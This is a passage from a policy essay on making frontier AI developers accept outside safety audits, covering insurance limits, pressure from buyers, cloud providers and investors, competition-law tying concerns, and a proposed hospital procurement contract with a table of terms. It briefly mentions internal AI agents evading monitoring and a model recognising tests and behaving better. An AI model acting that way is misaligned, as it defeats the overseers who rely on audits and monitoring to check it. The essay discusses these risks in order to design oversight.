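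The insurance on offer is small compared with the possible losses. OpenAI had obtained as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though Semafor notes that the figure is disputed. Armilla, which sells AI liability insurance, offers up to $25 million per company. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, which is five times OpenAI's reported cover and 60 times Armilla's limit. Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that an AI catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

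These limits affect what an insurer would bother to inspect. An insurer that sells a $300 million policy loses the same amount in a $300 million accident as in a $300 billion one, so it has good reason to check for common, moderate failures and much less reason to pay for a search for rare disasters. Brundage and colleagues similarly think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

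### Customers, cloud providers and investors

Large customers could refuse to buy models that no auditor has examined, as Miles Brundage suggested to Fortune. No public example of such a demand to a frontier developer has turned up. The closest evidence is from Armilla, which sells AI insurance and says some customers now want proof of such insurance before they sign a contract. Law Zava advises private buyers to copy parts of the US government's clause but cautions that they may lack its bargaining power. A bank also cares mostly about how a model handles banking, so it might pay to check for wrong account balances but probably not for signs that the developer's internal agents evade monitoring.

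Cloud providers have more leverage, because most developers need their computers to train a model. They could therefore set conditions before a model is trained, even if nobody plans to release it. None appears to require an outside safety audit. The largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also invest in AI developers or build competing models, so they have reasons both to protect their partners and to learn their rivals' secrets.

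No stock exchange appears to require such audits either. American securities law makes a company describe its important risks before it sells shares to the public, which is why investors can read Anthropic's warning about insurance. But the company writes that description itself, and financial auditors check its accounts, not its models. Brundage told Fortune that shareholders could sue a listed AI company that had hired no safety auditors if an accident hurt its share price. Such lawsuits depend on investors losing money, so the threat of them would do little about harms that fall on other people.

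Private investors could pressure even a developer with no products, because it still needs their money. No investor appears to have publicly made funding conditional on a safety audit. An investor has the most leverage before it hands over the money. Afterwards, a bad audit finding would lower the value of its own shares, so it may prefer to keep the finding quiet.

### Would the CMA's objection to tying apply?

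The CMA objected to Google's terms because a dominant company used access granted for search to support its own AI products. The same objection would apply if a cloud provider demanded to see a customer's training methods for safety reasons and then used them to improve its own models. The objection would be much weaker against an independent auditor that sells no AI.

Internal models are a harder case because companies never sell them. A gatekeeper might refuse to buy a company's public model unless an auditor could also inspect the internal one. This is itself a form of tying, since the condition for buying one product concerns another. The company could fairly ask why a customer such as a hospital needs to know about its research tools.

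Inspecting an internal model is reasonable if that model writes code for the hospital's product or helps guard its data. The purpose also differs from Google's, because the auditor would not use the access to compete with the company. But the justification weakens as the connection between the internal model and the product's model gets looser, and a gatekeeper with a lot of market power could abuse it. A contract should therefore name the internal systems that an auditor may inspect, explain how they affect the product, and forbid any other use of what the auditor learns.

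### A possible arrangement

A large public buyer is probably the best place to start, because it can set conditions in a contract without waiting for a new law. Suppose a national health service wants an AI model for its hospitals. Three months before the contract begins, an auditor chosen by the health service starts work at the AI company. The auditor can examine the model, the records of how the company built and approved it, and the internal models that affect it, but can't take the weights away.

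Once hospitals are using the model, the company commits to a complete list of the conversations staff have with it. Vetted researchers then choose a random sample and read it in a secure system, after software has removed patients' names. The public gets a short summary of what the auditor examined and concluded, and what the company refused to show. The table shows which case each term comes from and how the term would most probably fail.

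| Term | Case that supports it | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays the company only if it gives access | First Click Free and the US contract clause | Hospitals come to depend on the model, so the buyer ignores breaches |
| The buyer chooses and pays the auditor | The Commission's right to appoint experts under the AI Act | Good auditors are scarce, and the buyer accepts a weak one |
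| The public summary lists refusals | METR's list of evidence it could not discuss | The company agrees to everything but supplies vague records |
| Researchers read a random sample of outputs | The 20 million ChatGPT conversations and the DSA's vetting | The company leaves conversations off the list |
| The auditor inspects models, records and staff in full | METR's work at Anthropic | The company hides a model or a decision |
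| The auditor also tests the model through an ordinary account | Google's disguised visits and Llama 4 Maverick | The model recognises the tests and behaves better |
| An arbitrator settles disputes within days | The New York court and the DSA's deadlines | The two sides can't agree on an arbitrator |
| The auditor may use the material only for the audit | The CMA's rule on AI answers | An auditor later joins a rival and remembers what it read |
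| The audit lapses if the model changes materially | The seven-day notice in the US contract clause | The company calls a major change minor |
| Small breaches bring small penalties | Google's reluctance to remove large newspapers | The company treats the penalties as a running cost |

Small penalties matter because a gatekeeper may never use a very large one. If a health service's only option is to switch off a model that every hospital relies on, the company can safely miss a deadline. A threat to withhold 2% of a payment is more credible because it is easier to carry out.

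A hidden model would be the hardest failure for an auditor to catch alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, since employees may know about a model or decision that isn't in any record. They also suggest placing auditors permanently inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the most important banks. A permanent auditor would have more chances to notice something missing but could also become too friendly with the staff.

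A company that expects a bad finding could still decline the contract, as in the last row of the invented example. That would protect the hospitals, which could buy another model, but the company's other customers might never learn why it had declined. The health service should therefore also publish the names of bidders that refused an audit.

The arrangement puts no pressure on a developer that sells nothing to governments. Brundage and colleagues note that a law could instead require audits of any company or system above a set threshold. If the threshold depended on something like the computing power used in training, the requirement could apply before a company decided whether to release the model. Lawmakers would have to decide what auditors should check, because most existing laws require a company to have a safety policy without specifying how good it must be.
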